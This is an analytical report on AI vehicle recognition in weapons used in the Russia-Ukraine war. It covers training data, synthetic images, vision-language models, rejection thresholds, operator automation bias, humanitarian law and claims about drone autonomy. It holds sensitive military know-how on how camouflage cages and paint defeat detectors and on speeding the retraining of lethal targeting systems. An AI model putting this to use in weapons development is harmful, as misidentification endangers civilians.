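The company describes its footage as already labeled, and RBC-Ukraine mentions "preliminary labelling and verification". At 30 frames per second, 500,000 hours of video contain 54 billion frames, so people can't have drawn boxes around the vehicles in all of them. The labels may cover selected frames or whole clips, or software may have produced many of them. A label such as "tank" for a two-minute clip helps people find footage, but it doesn't show a detector where the tank is.

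Ukraine's public descriptions of Avengers Labs list broad categories such as tanks, artillery, air defense systems, infantry and aerial targets, without specifying whether the labels distinguish a T-72 from a T-80, or a caged tank from a plain one. Without a label for cages, a developer can't count the caged tanks or measure accuracy on them separately. Adding the label to a sample would take little work, since about 1,100 randomly chosen tank frames from different flights would be enough to estimate the share with cages to within 3 percentage points.

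Old data is a problem mainly for outsiders. The ministry adds new material continually, but Livingstone reports that it delays releasing the data to avoid endangering soldiers who are still fighting. The length of the delay isn't public. If it were 20 days, the 23-day loop in the example would become 43 days, and a company that relied on the platform would never catch up with an enemy that repaints every 30 days. The company could still train on the general variety of wartime vehicles. Published accounts give no dates for Enabled Intelligence's footage, and footage from 2022 would contain few of the shells, cable strands and factory kits that appeared later.

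Both collections almost certainly contain many modified vehicles, because they come from a front where cages and nets are common, but nobody has published the share. UNITED24 Media's article on using the data to train AI, which draws on an interview with Danylo Tsvok, head of the ministry's AI center, includes vehicles whose crews try to conceal them among the examples that AI needs. This suggests that the ministry knows about the problem, though it doesn't show how well the dataset covers it.

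Such a dataset can also leave out the hardest cases, because labelers mark only the vehicles they can see. A tank hidden so well that neither the labeler nor the existing software notices it gets no box, and the network treats it as background in training. A second source, such as a later flight that films the same tank leaving its hiding place, corrects this, but more footage alone does not.

The ministry's performance figures don't separate out modified vehicles either. It reports that the detection system finds 70% of enemy targets in real time, but gives no figures for different vehicles or for false alarms. It gave the same 70% for enemy equipment in 2025, so the 2026 statement may repeat the older measurement. Its other figure from 2025 is the time the system takes to detect an individual object, 2.2 seconds.

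How long a real update takes is not public. UNITED24 Media writes that Ukrainian technology can go from an idea to testing within weeks, and that the Iron Range, a state testing ground, ran more than 550 tests in its first year. These figures cover new equipment of all kinds, so a model update could be much quicker, or could be delayed by other work.

### Generated and simulated pictures

In the invented example, collecting pictures takes longer than any other step. Developers can shorten it by making some of the pictures themselves. Fokkinga and colleagues measured how well this works for 15 types of military vehicle. They trained a detector on 8 or 24 web photographs of each type and then added artificial pictures from two sources.

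The first source was FLUX, a text-to-image generator. It can draw a plausible armored vehicle but can't accurately draw the details of a particular type. The researchers therefore tuned a separate copy for each type on the same 8 or 24 photographs, training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. Language models wrote the descriptions, and each copy produced 150 pictures. The detector GroundingDINO drew the boxes, using the prompt "military vehicle". Each copy draws only one type, so the pictures didn't need to be labeled by hand.

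The second source was conventional simulation, with 150 renderings of a 3D model of each type. The table gives mAP at an overlap threshold of 0.5 on 449 other real photographs.

| Training pictures | With 8 real photographs per type | With 24 real photographs per type |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 62.9 | 83.1 |
| Generated only | 48.8 | 57.7 |
| Real and generated | 70.9 | 85.9 |
| Real and generated from 3D outlines | 76.0 | 88.2 |
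| Real and 3D renderings | 77.8 | 87.9 |
| Real, generated from 3D outlines, and 3D renderings | 82.7 | 89.3 |

Renderings without real photographs scored 26.6. The generator tended to draw vehicles from the front or slightly to the side, whatever angle the text specified. The outlines in the fourth row, taken from 3D models, solved this by making the generator draw each vehicle at the outline's angle.

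With all the artificial pictures, 8 photographs per type did about as well as 24 without them (82.7 against 83.1). In the timing example, if drones film two or three newly painted trucks a day, not having to find 16 of them would save about a week and roughly double the 7 days for which the model is current. Tuning the generator and making the pictures would take up some of the time saved.

However, the researchers used another 10 real photographs per type to choose the best saved version of each detector, so the smaller set needed 18 in total, not counting any for a final test. The best results also depended on a 3D model of the vehicle, and an army would have to add every new cage to that model. Without any 3D model, 8 photographs plus generated pictures scored 70.9, well below the score with 24 photographs.

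The photographs were mostly close-ups, in which the detector had little trouble finding the vehicle. Fokkinga and colleagues infer that the gains came mainly from naming vehicles more accurately, and suggest testing on smaller and more distant objects. Vehicles seen from a drone fit that description. The experiment also did not involve any change in appearance. If an army tuned a generator on eight pictures of a new cage, all showing the same two tanks, the generator would probably reproduce those two tanks from slightly different angles.

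Other research helps explain why artificial pictures work poorly unless a few real ones are added. Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, reviewed why detectors trained on artificial images perform worse on real ones. One possible cause is that the network relies on flaws in the artificial pictures, such as textures that vary too little, and a few real examples correct this. They also cite evidence that detectors trained on real and on artificial images differ mainly in their later layers. A few real pictures may be enough to adjust how those layers combine features, without relearning the features.

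Several studies in the review found that variety helped more than realism. Before the enemy changes anything, developers could render trucks in hundreds of random paint schemes, including implausible ones, and tanks under random frames. Stripes might then already fall within the range of the training data when they first appear, in which case the system wouldn't need retraining to recognize them. But Hofmeijer and colleagues caution that broader training data won't necessarily cover what a system will meet, because some real variation is unpredictable.

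Artificial pictures can also serve as test data. After seeing a new cage design once, developers could render it, estimate how much it reduces their current model's accuracy, and decide whether an update is worthwhile. The estimate will be unreliable if the simulation is unrealistic.

### Naming a vehicle from a description

Vision-language models, which take in both pictures and text, could remove most of the retraining loop. They have learned about so many objects that they can often name one without any training pictures of it. Ranasinghe and colleagues tested 13 of these models on military vehicles. The models were bad at locating objects, so a separate detector, given the single search term "vehicle", first drew a box around each vehicle. Each model then named what was in the box.

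The images came from the US Army collection that DSIAC distributes and showed eight types of vehicle at 1,000 to 5,000 meters. The table gives the model's percent accuracy when it chose from a list that included "novel" and reasoned step by step about the vehicle's features before answering.

| Model | 1,000 m | 2,000 m | 3,000–5,000 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.6 | 73.5 | 36.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.7 | 70.4 | 32.8 |
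| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.5 | 66.1 | 30.7 |
| CogVLM, the best open model | 68.1 | 58.0 | 20.7 |
| CLIP | 18.4 | 14.2 | 1.4 |

The first two columns show good results for models that had no special training on these vehicles. Accuracy fell by about half or more at longer range, where a vehicle covers few pixels and broad knowledge can't replace the missing detail. The list and the step-by-step reasoning helped a little. GPT-4o got 67.2% at 1,000 meters when it was asked only to name the vehicle.

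The 67.2% score measures how consistently a model named each vehicle type, which is a weaker achievement than naming it correctly. The models' free answers often didn't match the official names, so the researchers counted the word a model used most often for each type as correct. If a model called most BMP-2s "tank", then "tank" became the right answer for a BMP-2. The results with a fixed list don't have this flaw.

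All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones are far more capable. There doesn't seem to be a comparable public test of 2026 models, so the table is better read as a lower bound on current performance. The best CLIP-type model in TNO's study of artificial covering scored 88.5% on clean photographs, which also suggests that the table understates what current models can do. Newer models may still face the same limit at long range.

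The models could give persuasive but wrong explanations. In simulated rain, one model labeled a tank a boat, citing its curved hull and the water around it. The gains were also smaller on thermal images, and Hofmeijer and colleagues note that this is likely because such models learn mostly from color pictures. For radar, *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* leaves zero-shot naming to future work.

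Speed is the other obstacle. Ranasinghe and colleagues consider large models hard to use in real time and propose using them to teach small ones. In the update loop, a large model on a server could label new footage in hours, and the developers would train the drone's detector on those labels. But at 74% accuracy, about a quarter of the labels would be wrong, and the errors would probably be systematic. If the large model mistook caged tanks for trucks, the drone's detector would learn the same mistake. People would still have to check a sample of each new appearance, which is quicker than labeling everything.

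Written descriptions can also replace retraining. Chang and Chen (2025) tested this on civilian cars in *Zero-Shot Vehicle Model Recognition via Text-Based Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. One model describes the car in a picture, software finds the closest entries in a database of written descriptions, and a language model picks the make and model from them. To add a new car, someone writes a paragraph about it. The method improved recognition by nearly 20% over CLIP.

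For a new cage, the equivalent would be an entry such as "T-72 with a folding slatted frame over the front of the turret", which an analyst could write within minutes of seeing the first photograph. The method fails if the first model's description leaves out the features that matter. The description would probably include a large frame, but it is much more likely to omit the road wheels that distinguish a T-72 from a T-80. When a cage hides the turret, those wheels may be the only clue left.

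## What a system does with a doubtful target

Between updates, a recognition system will encounter vehicles that it can't identify with confidence. A rejection threshold only marks them as doubtful, so developers and commanders have to decide in advance what the system does next. The table shows how the main options would work for two objects with low scores, a working T-72 under a cage and a combine harvester.

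| Response to a low score | Caged T-72 | Combine harvester | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the object | The tank escapes | No harm | Nothing |
| Ask a person | The person probably sees a tank | The person probably sees a harvester | A radio link and a free operator |
| Report a broader label | "Tank" or "armored vehicle" | Possibly "armored vehicle", which is wrong | Classes arranged in groups |
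| Keep watching | More detail, but the cage stays | More detail, which may settle the question | Time and battery |
| Proceed on the best guess | The drone hits a tank | The drone hits a farmer | Nothing |

A broader label works when the software's scores are split between similar known types, as with the caged tank, whose type scores were added together to give "tank". It can make the error worse when the object belongs to none of the known classes. All three classes in this report's first example were armored vehicles, so adding the harvester's scores gives "armored vehicle" 100%. The software should therefore check whether the object resembles any known class before it chooses how specific a label to report. In that example, the harvester's energy score is 2.1 and the T-72's is 5.1, so an energy threshold of 3 would reject the harvester before its scores are added.

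Watching for longer helps most when the vehicle is small in the image. With the sensor used earlier to illustrate Johnson's criteria, recognition was possible at about 2.8 kilometers and identification at 1.7. A drone flying at 60 kilometers per hour covers the difference in just over a minute. If a cage hides the turret, more frames from the same angle add little, so the drone should move to where it can see the road wheels.

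### The share answered and the error rate

*Know When to Abstain* traces the theory of declining to answer to a 1970 paper by Chow. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) describes Chow's rule as predicting the most probable class only when confidence is high enough. The costs of the two possible mistakes determine how high that is. If *p* is the probability that the best label is right, *C*ₑ the cost of a wrong label and *C*ᵣ the cost of declining, the system should answer when

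*p* > 1 − *C*ᵣ/*C*ₑ.

If a wrong label is five times as bad as having an analyst take a second look, the threshold for accepting the label is 80% confidence. If a wrong strike is 1,000 times as bad as letting a vehicle go, the threshold for striking is 99.9%. These thresholds assume that the system's confidence is a true probability, which a softmax value often isn't.

Two quantities describe the result of any threshold. Coverage is the share of cases that the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) gives general formulas, which for a test on *n* vehicles become

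coverage = (1/*n*) Σ *g*ᵢ

selective risk = Σ *ℓ*ᵢ*g*ᵢ / Σ *g*ᵢ,

where *g*ᵢ is 1 if the system answers for vehicle *i* and 0 if it declines, and *ℓ*ᵢ is 1 if the label is wrong and 0 if it is right.

Suppose a system detects 1,000 different vehicles, 20 of which are types absent from training. For simplicity, assume that it names every known vehicle correctly. The moderate threshold accepts 95% of known vehicles and rejects 60% of those of new types (an FPR95 of 40%). The strict threshold accepts 70% of known vehicles and rejects 90% of those of new types.

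| Threshold | Known vehicles flagged | New types flagged | Coverage | Selective risk | Share of flags that are new types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 100% | 2.0% | – |
| Moderate | 49 | 12 | 93.9% | 0.9% | 20% |
| Strict | 294 | 18 | 68.8% | 0.3% | 6% |

The moderate threshold more than halves the error rate but leaves 61 cases unanswered. The strict threshold catches six more new types but also flags 245 more ordinary vehicles.

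According to *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), Geifman and El-Yaniv showed in 2017 how to choose a threshold on the highest softmax value so that the error rate stays below a set level with high probability. Like the class-specific thresholds described earlier, this one has to be set on pictures of vehicles like those in the field. Ukraine's defense ministry has such pictures. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a separate validation set that includes tanks in bushes, under camouflage and with anti-drone nets. The report doesn't say whether developers use the set to choose rejection thresholds.

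### What false flags do to an operator

At 30 seconds per flag, an operator needs about half an hour to check the 61 flags raised at the moderate threshold. About one in five concerns a new type, so an operator who dismissed every flag without looking would be right 80% of the time but would miss all 12 new types the software had caught. Checking the flags at the strict threshold would take more than two and a half hours, and about one in 17 would be useful.

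Cages make this worse. Suppose 200 of the 980 known vehicles have cages, and the moderate threshold rejects 23% of the caged ones, as in the earlier example of shifted scores. The system then flags 85 known vehicles instead of 49, and the share of flags that concern new types falls to 12%. But a real system misnames some known vehicles, and flagging those is useful. If the system had misnamed 15 of the original 49, 27 of the 61 flags, or 44%, would have prevented an error.

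In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) describe an Australian experiment in which 81 officer cadets watched short films of a person who produced either a weapon or a harmless object, such as a camera, and decided whether to shoot. Some films carried on-screen labels like those from recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. The labels had no significant effect on the cadets' decisions, even when the researchers darkened and blurred the films for a second group. Many participants said they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake.

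The cadets had 20 seconds per film and could usually see what the person held, whereas an operator often can't make out a distant vehicle. The second group also had only 27 people, too few to rule out a moderate effect. Still, if many cadets lost trust in the labels after one error, an operator would probably lose trust in flags that are wrong four times out of five.

Developers can reduce operators' workload without changing the threshold. They can send one flag per vehicle instead of one per video frame, and put the vehicles that most need a decision first. They can also ask an easier question, since an operator can often tell at a glance whether a vehicle is military but would need a minute to tell whether it is a T-72 or a T-80.

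### When the radio link fails

All of this assumes that the operator can see the drone's images. CSIS reports that jamming disrupts drones' communications and sensor feeds, so recognition has to run on the drone itself. Referring a doubtful target to a person, one of the options in the first table, is then impossible just when the drone depends most on its own software.

In the example with 1,000 vehicles, the drones must then either leave all 61 flagged vehicles alone, including 49 that the software had named correctly, or treat all 61 as if a person had approved them. Neither rule helps with the eight new types that the software confidently misnamed. Ignoring an object is a bigger problem for a one-way attack drone than for an analyst, because the drone can't wait until someone is free to look. The drone is lost if its battery runs out before it finds something it can name.

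Target lock avoids most of this problem. The operator picks an object on the screen while the link still works, and the software follows that patch of the image from frame to frame. As with the striped trucks, the software doesn't have to recognize the object, so the target stays the same even if the vehicle has a cage or is an entirely new type. The operator can still choose the wrong object, and the lock can slip to a neighboring vehicle or fail in smoke. If the software then searches for the target again by type, it has to recognize the vehicle, and the same problem returns.

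Locking on from further away gives jamming less chance to interfere before the operator chooses a target. CSIS reports that recognition and lock-on ranges grew from 300 meters to an average of 1 kilometer in combat. At 100 kilometers per hour, a drone covers 300 meters in 11 seconds and 1 kilometer in 36. At the longer range, the operator sees less detail when choosing, and a civilian car has more time to pull up beside the target after the link has failed.

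### People confirming machine suggestions

Even with a working link, the operator may accept the software's suggestion without checking it. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes this over-reliance, called automation bias, from algorithm aversion, which is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. An operator who relies too much on the software can make an error of commission by accepting a wrong name for a new vehicle, or an error of omission by overlooking a tank because the software drew no box around it.

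Their experiment tested errors of commission. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, had seven or ten seconds to judge from wing and tail shapes whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same task in 2022.

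In all the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. Among trials where the AI was wrong, the paper's statistical model gives rates of 8.3% and 18.2%. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. That is sensible if the testing covered the conditions at hand, but people could place the same trust in a system's labels for caged tanks when it had been thoroughly tested only on plain ones.

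The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which probably overstates their aversion to it. The paper counts advice as followed only if the participant switched to it. Its 516 cadet trials are close to the expected total for easy pictures with AI advice, which is about 524 (236 cadets, five easy pictures each, AI advice in four of nine conditions). The 45% therefore probably includes many trials in which the participant's first answer was already right.

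*Black Box Warfare*, a study in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, is closer to real targeting. According to the abstract reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting aid in two experiments and were averse to its recommendations, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily if human intelligence officers, rather than the aid, had supplied the information. Giving them more detail eliminated the difference. Shereshevsky adds that this is a single study with clear limitations.

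Neither experiment reproduces the conditions that most favor over-reliance. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more errors of over-reliance with an aid that is consistently highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. In the operator example, the software gives 939 labels without a flag, of which 931 are correct and eight are wrong. After a few weeks of such labels, an operator has little reason to check the next one. A 12-minute survey can't measure how those weeks affect an operator's attention.

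Kahn and colleagues also doubt early reports that Israeli operators had only seconds to judge each suggestion from Lavender, a system used in Gaza to identify suspected combatants. They think its use reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. If so, commanders made much of the decision when they accepted those levels, before any operator saw a name.

### Doubt in the law of armed conflict

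Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, and to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't one. If there is doubt about an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, they must presume that it is civilian. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), by the International Committee of the Red Cross, applies these rules to weapons that select their own targets. It treats tanks and armored personnel carriers as military by nature, but a civilian truck as a target only while an army is using it. A weapon looking for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over could easily strike similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

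A system's confidence score doesn't measure legal doubt. A system that can't distinguish a T-72 from a T-80 gives each type a low score, but the vehicle is a tank either way, and so military by nature. A 99% score for "truck" doesn't establish whether the vehicle is military by nature. Even a high score for "tank" can be insufficient to establish a lawful target, because the ICRC holds that an object whose destruction no longer offers a definite military advantage isn't one. That rule may well exclude a burned-out hull, but it probably doesn't exclude an abandoned tank that the enemy could recover.

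The law doesn't require certainty, as the legal scholar Charles Trumbull points out in the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). Attackers must make reasonable, good-faith judgments from the information they have or should have. Trumbull imagines a drone that recognizes armored vehicles 99% of the time but also mistakes 10% of school buses for armored vehicles. If it met five armored vehicles and 20 buses, it would attack about five armored vehicles and two buses. Better recognition would reduce these mistakes, but Trumbull suggests flying the drone at night, when buses are empty, and keeping it at least 500 feet from schools, since its error rate on buses matters only if it meets them.

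The ICRC wants a treaty that limits autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, and to places without civilians. The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to use one without knowing which objects other than enemy military vehicles could trigger a strike. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics of autonomous weapons misunderstand the principle of distinction and define the weapons too broadly. On either view, a commander needs to know what the software does with buses, tractors and unfamiliar trucks, and a test with only tanks can't show that.

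Locking on to a target that a person has already chosen does not by itself make a weapon autonomous under the ICRC's definition. The duty to cancel an attack still applies, but the operator can't cancel it once the link to the drone is lost. Any check for civilians near the target therefore has to come before the lock, or the drone needs a way to break off the attack without instructions.

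## Claims of autonomous recognition in Russian and Ukrainian weapons

How much harm a misidentification can do depends on which decisions a weapon leaves to its software. Public descriptions often leave this unclear, because makers call a drone "AI-powered" whether it tracks a truck that an operator chose or chooses the truck itself. Ukraine has no legal definition of autonomy, according to CSIS, and Ukrainian sources often call any unmanned vehicle with a basic automatic function autonomous. The US Department of Defense uses the term "autonomous weapon system" only for one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention.

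### Three levels and five kinds of evidence

Most claims fit one of three levels:

- **Follow:** a pilot picks an object on the screen, and the software steers toward it. This is target lock.
- **Suggest:** the software finds and names objects, and a person decides what to attack.
- **Select:** the software finds an object and attacks it without anyone approving that particular object.

A cage barely matters at the follow level, because the pilot has already recognized the tank. At the suggest level, the software may draw no box or give the wrong name, but a person watching can correct it. At the select level, the drone acts on the software's mistake. A weapon's success at the follow level is therefore not evidence that its software can recognize a caged tank.

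The evidence for a claim also varies in strength.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Maker's statement | What the product is supposed to do | Whether it does so in combat |
| Official statement | What an army says it uses | How anyone measured the result |
| Combat video | That a strike happened, sometimes that a lock held | Who chose the target, and how many flights failed |
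| Examination of wreckage | Cameras, processor, memory, radio links | What the software did in flight |
| Independent test | Error rates under known conditions | Performance under other conditions |

The order is only rough. If a wreck has no receiver for a control link, nobody could have approved the strike by radio. No manufacturer's statement can establish that as firmly. But the wreck can't show whether the drone was searching for tanks or flying to stored coordinates.

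The next table places eight systems on both scales. None of them appears to have a published independent test.

| System | Date of the claim | Level claimed | Best public evidence for that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lancet, Russian attack drone | 2023 | Select | Maker's statement |
| Saker Scout, Ukrainian drone | Autumn 2023 | Select | Maker's statement |
| Avengers, Ukrainian video-analysis software | 2024 to 2026 | Suggest | Official statement |
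| HX-2, German-made attack drone | December 2024 | Between follow and select | Maker's statement |
| Tyuvik, Russian light attack drone | May 2025 | Follow | Maker's statement |
| V2U, Russian attack drone | May and June 2025 | Select | Examination of recovered drones, for the hardware only |
| The Fourth Law's guidance module, Ukrainian | Autumn 2025 | Follow | Maker's statement |
| Hornet, US-made attack drone | 2026 | Unclear | Remarks by Russian bloggers |

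### February 2024: Lancet and Saker Scout

In autumn 2023, a version of Russia's Lancet drone and Ukraine's Saker Scout drone both seemed able to recognize targets on their own. By February 20, 2024, when Breaking Defense published *The revolution that wasn't*, specialists doubted that either could.

The doubts about the Lancet came partly from its videos. Since the autumn, recordings of operators' screens had often shown the words "target locked" and a box that moved with the target. On February 14, the journalist David Hambling wrote in Forbes that videos from roughly the previous two weeks seemed to show neither. He concluded that Russia had introduced the software too early and withdrawn it. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, Sam Bendett of the think tank CNA and Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist of the Army Research Laboratory, all found this plausible.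 Kott added that no independent confirmation had appeared and that perhaps none could exist.

The missing boxes are weak evidence of a recall. Russia could have turned off the display and kept the tracking, or different units could have supplied the videos from those two weeks. The boxes were also weak evidence that the software worked, since a video can't show whether the software was steering the drone or only highlighting the target for the operator.

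In footage published in late January 2024, a Lancet locked onto an armored vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). This looks like a failure at the follow level, the easiest of the three. The institute also found that footage showed Lancets hitting some artillery and rocket launchers but not going after camouflaged targets. That could reflect a limit of the software or the targets operators preferred.

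There was even less to examine for the Saker Scout. Pettyjohn was "definitely on the skeptical side" about whether the drone could find a target and decide to kill it without a human, as it was supposed to. Pettyjohn also doubted that such drones would spread in this war, because both armies depended on cheap drones and accepted that many would fail.

Kott thought that recognition didn't need to be perfect, and that in many cases 20% would be good enough for an army fighting for its existence. This is a fair point about drones that would otherwise miss, but it is less convincing for drones that choose their own targets. If such a system is wrong about 80% of its targets, it attacks other things, rather than just wasting drones by missing 80% of tanks.

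### June 2025: Tyuvik and the V2U

Sixteen months later, the Institute for the Study of War still judged that neither side was using drones with AI at scale. Its account includes one Russian claim at the follow level and one at the select level.

The developers of the Tyuvik drone announced serial production in mid-May 2025. They say it attacks on its own after its operators have chosen the target. Russian drone experts claimed that its autopilot relies on stored maps and image recognition. Image recognition here probably means comparing the ground below with the map, which requires no knowledge of vehicles. If so, the Tyuvik navigates without satellites and follows a target that a person chose.

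The Institute for the Study of War reported the other, much bolder claim, that a Russian drone finds, classifies and selects targets, and that no operator has to authorize the strike. On May 18, a Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist observed a group of six of these drones with wings in different colors, apparently so that they could recognize one another. Each reportedly had a range of up to 80 kilometers and carried a 3-kilogram warhead, a high-resolution camera, a laser rangefinder, a Jetson module (a small computer built to run neural networks) and more than 100 gigabytes of storage. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day in groups of two to six. The description fits the V2U, which Ukraine's military intelligence described in June 2025, although the institute doesn't use that name.

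The V2U's hardware makes it plausible that the drone selects its own targets. Its Jetson module can run a detector like those used in studies of military vehicles, and its storage could hold maps for a long flight. But the same parts would suit a drone that only matches terrain and follows a target. Better evidence would be the list of classes and the detection threshold in the drone's software, if Ukrainian engineers could extract them, or a series of strikes at places where no operator could have seen the target. Either would show that the V2U selects targets, but not how often it selects the wrong ones.

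A Ukrainian developer who had tested drones with machine vision for almost two years told reporters in May 2025 that the technology was still "raw" and its performance was mediocre on the small drones used along the front. Guidance in the last part of the flight usually worked on fixed-wing drones, but quadcopters had trouble with moving targets, and their cameras couldn't recognize targets at 500 meters.

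CSIS, which had interviewed officers and manufacturers, reported more favorable figures earlier that year, with recognition at an average of 1 kilometer in combat and up to 2 kilometers in ideal conditions. The difference could come entirely from the cameras. If a quadcopter's camera has a view 90 degrees wide and 720 pixels across, the 6.9-meter hull of a T-72 covers about 5 pixels at 500 meters. A camera with a 30-degree view and 1,280 pixels puts about 16 pixels on the same hull at 1 kilometer. Recognition ranges therefore can't be compared without knowing the camera and the size of the target. "Recognition" may also mean only that the software found something like a vehicle.

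The institute also described a Ukrainian carrier drone, the GOGOL-M, whose makers reported its first autonomous missions in May 2025. It releases two small attack drones up to 300 kilometers from its base. Mykhailo Fedorov, then minister for digital transformation, said that the state defense platform Brave1 had created and tested a carrier that could find and strike aircraft and air defenses by itself. Both claims are at the select level and come from people with an interest in the project. Parked aircraft and fixed installations would be easier to find than vehicles, since they are large and often stay where satellite images last showed them.

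### What has changed by late 2026

Drones with some form of machine vision have become far more common. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year, according to CSIS. In late summer 2026, *Smart weapons*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, reported that Ukrainian forces were striking targets with more than 70 systems that use AI and computer vision. Over 200 Ukrainian companies make such drones, the state's online market offers 46 AI products, and the ministry wants every drone at the front to have this software. The number of systems doesn't show how many drones of each type fly or what level each reaches.

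The most common use is still the follow level. In LB.ua's *The question is not how to achieve 100% autonomy* (June 2026), Danylo Tsvok, head of the ministry's AI center, said that guidance in the last part of the flight was one of the most prominent uses on the market. More than a dozen developers, soldiers and analysts described a similar situation in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* (spring 2026). A programmer in Ukraine's National Guard said that tracking, assisted navigation and visual locking existed, but that a reliable system that searches, identifies, decides and attacks alone was extremely difficult to build at scale. Another National Guard developer said that both sides could already go further but weren't doing so widely, and expected more adoption within 18 months.

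Official descriptions have moved closer to the select level since then. In August 2026, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine listed two of the most common uses for models trained on its Avengers data. In one, an operator picks a target and the drone corrects its own course at the end of the flight. In the other, the drone enters an assigned area, detects a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". If that logic is to attack, nobody approves the strike on that particular vehicle.

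According to the *Smart weapons* statement, however, a human operator makes the final decision on choosing and attacking a target. The two statements are compatible if the drone in the second scenario reports back before it attacks, or if the ministry counts choosing the area and type of target as the human decision. They conflict if the operator must look at the vehicle before deciding. A reader can't tell which applies to any of the 70 systems.

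Press reports from the autumn show the same tension. An October report from Radio Svoboda, RFE/RL's Ukrainian service, is headlined "Found it, hit it. Now without an operator" (translated), and quotes a soldier who says the AI detects a target a kilometer away and puts a box around it when the person may not see it. The headline describes the select level, but a box on a person's screen is the suggest level. That month, Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Ukrajina testira dronove s umjetnom inteligencijom* (2026), from RFE/RL's Balkan service, reported that military officials say people still decide on lethal force, while developers warn that autonomous weapons are getting closer. In September, УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) concluded that AI helps drones and missiles navigate and recognize targets under jamming but can't yet fully replace the operator.

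Less is public about Russia. Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, told Euromaidan Press that data from Russian munitions made by ZALA, the Lancet's manufacturer, showed their AI getting "better and better". Hipp has seen data that outsiders haven't, but he also sells a competing product. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War said that Russian operators still had to determine the target before the drone pursued it, and that the drones could not yet do so automatically. In September, after that interview, Serhii Beskrestnov said that Russia already had autonomous AI-guided drones. This may reflect a real advance, but it is one official's assessment of the enemy and includes no error rates.

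Tsvok thinks full autonomy makes sense in some cases, such as a gun turret facing a direction from which only the enemy can come, with no friendly forces in the area. The turret needs hardly any ability to identify vehicles, because it can treat anything that approaches as the enemy. Disguising a tank's shape with a cage would therefore not protect it, and a tractor that strayed into the area would be in serious danger. Where civilians may be present, Tsvok favors keeping a person involved in the decision.

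### The Hornet and the HX-2

The Hornet, a foreign-made drone, has a reputation for AI, but little information is public about what its software recognizes. It is made by Perennial Autonomy, the company of the former Google chief Eric Schmidt. The Insider's *General AI* (2026) calls the company one of the key players in the AI transformation at the Ukrainian front. A Russian blogger believes the army painted trucks in stripes to defeat the Hornet, which is evidence of what Russian soldiers fear. They could be right, since they see where it strikes, but they don't see whether a person or the software picked the target.

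Helsing, the German company that makes the HX-2, was more specific when it announced the drone in December 2024. It said the HX-2 could search for, re-identify and attack targets without a signal, and that a human operator stays "in or on the loop" for all critical decisions. A person in the loop approves each attack, and a person on the loop supervises and can intervene. The operator can do neither without a signal, so both claims can be true only if the operator chooses the target before the signal is lost and the drone then finds that same target again.

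Finding a particular vehicle again is easier than identifying an unknown one, because the drone carries a recent picture of it. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* described a test of this method in western Ukraine in 2025. A V-BAT, a reconnaissance drone that costs about a million dollars, photographed a civilian car from every angle and sent the pictures to the D4, a cheap attack drone, which used them to find the car. Light rain blurred the D4's camera and sent it off course for about 20 minutes before it recovered and reached the car.

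A cage would hardly affect this method if the reconnaissance pictures already showed it, and the drone needs no training data for the new design. But if the crew drove away, the drone could lock onto a similar vehicle nearby. The method extends target lock over a longer distance, so the person who studied the pictures does the recognition.

### Real gains under jamming

Developers and soldiers who report large gains may well be right even if the software recognizes very little. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of The Fourth Law, told the Kyiv Independent that its roughly $70 module had raised one brigade's hit rate from 20% to 80% in preliminary results. CSIS reports almost the same improvement for drones with automatic navigation, from 10–20% to 70–80%. The two figures may not be independent, because CSIS relied partly on interviews with Ukrainian manufacturers.

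CSIS adds that success becomes "three to four times" more likely, which follows from a starting success rate of 20%. From 10%, the increase would be seven or eight times. CSIS also notes that precision isn't very high, and that Ukrainian forces count on a hit within a "reasonable radius", not at a particular point. A drone that lands two meters away may count as a success against a truck but would probably leave a tank working.

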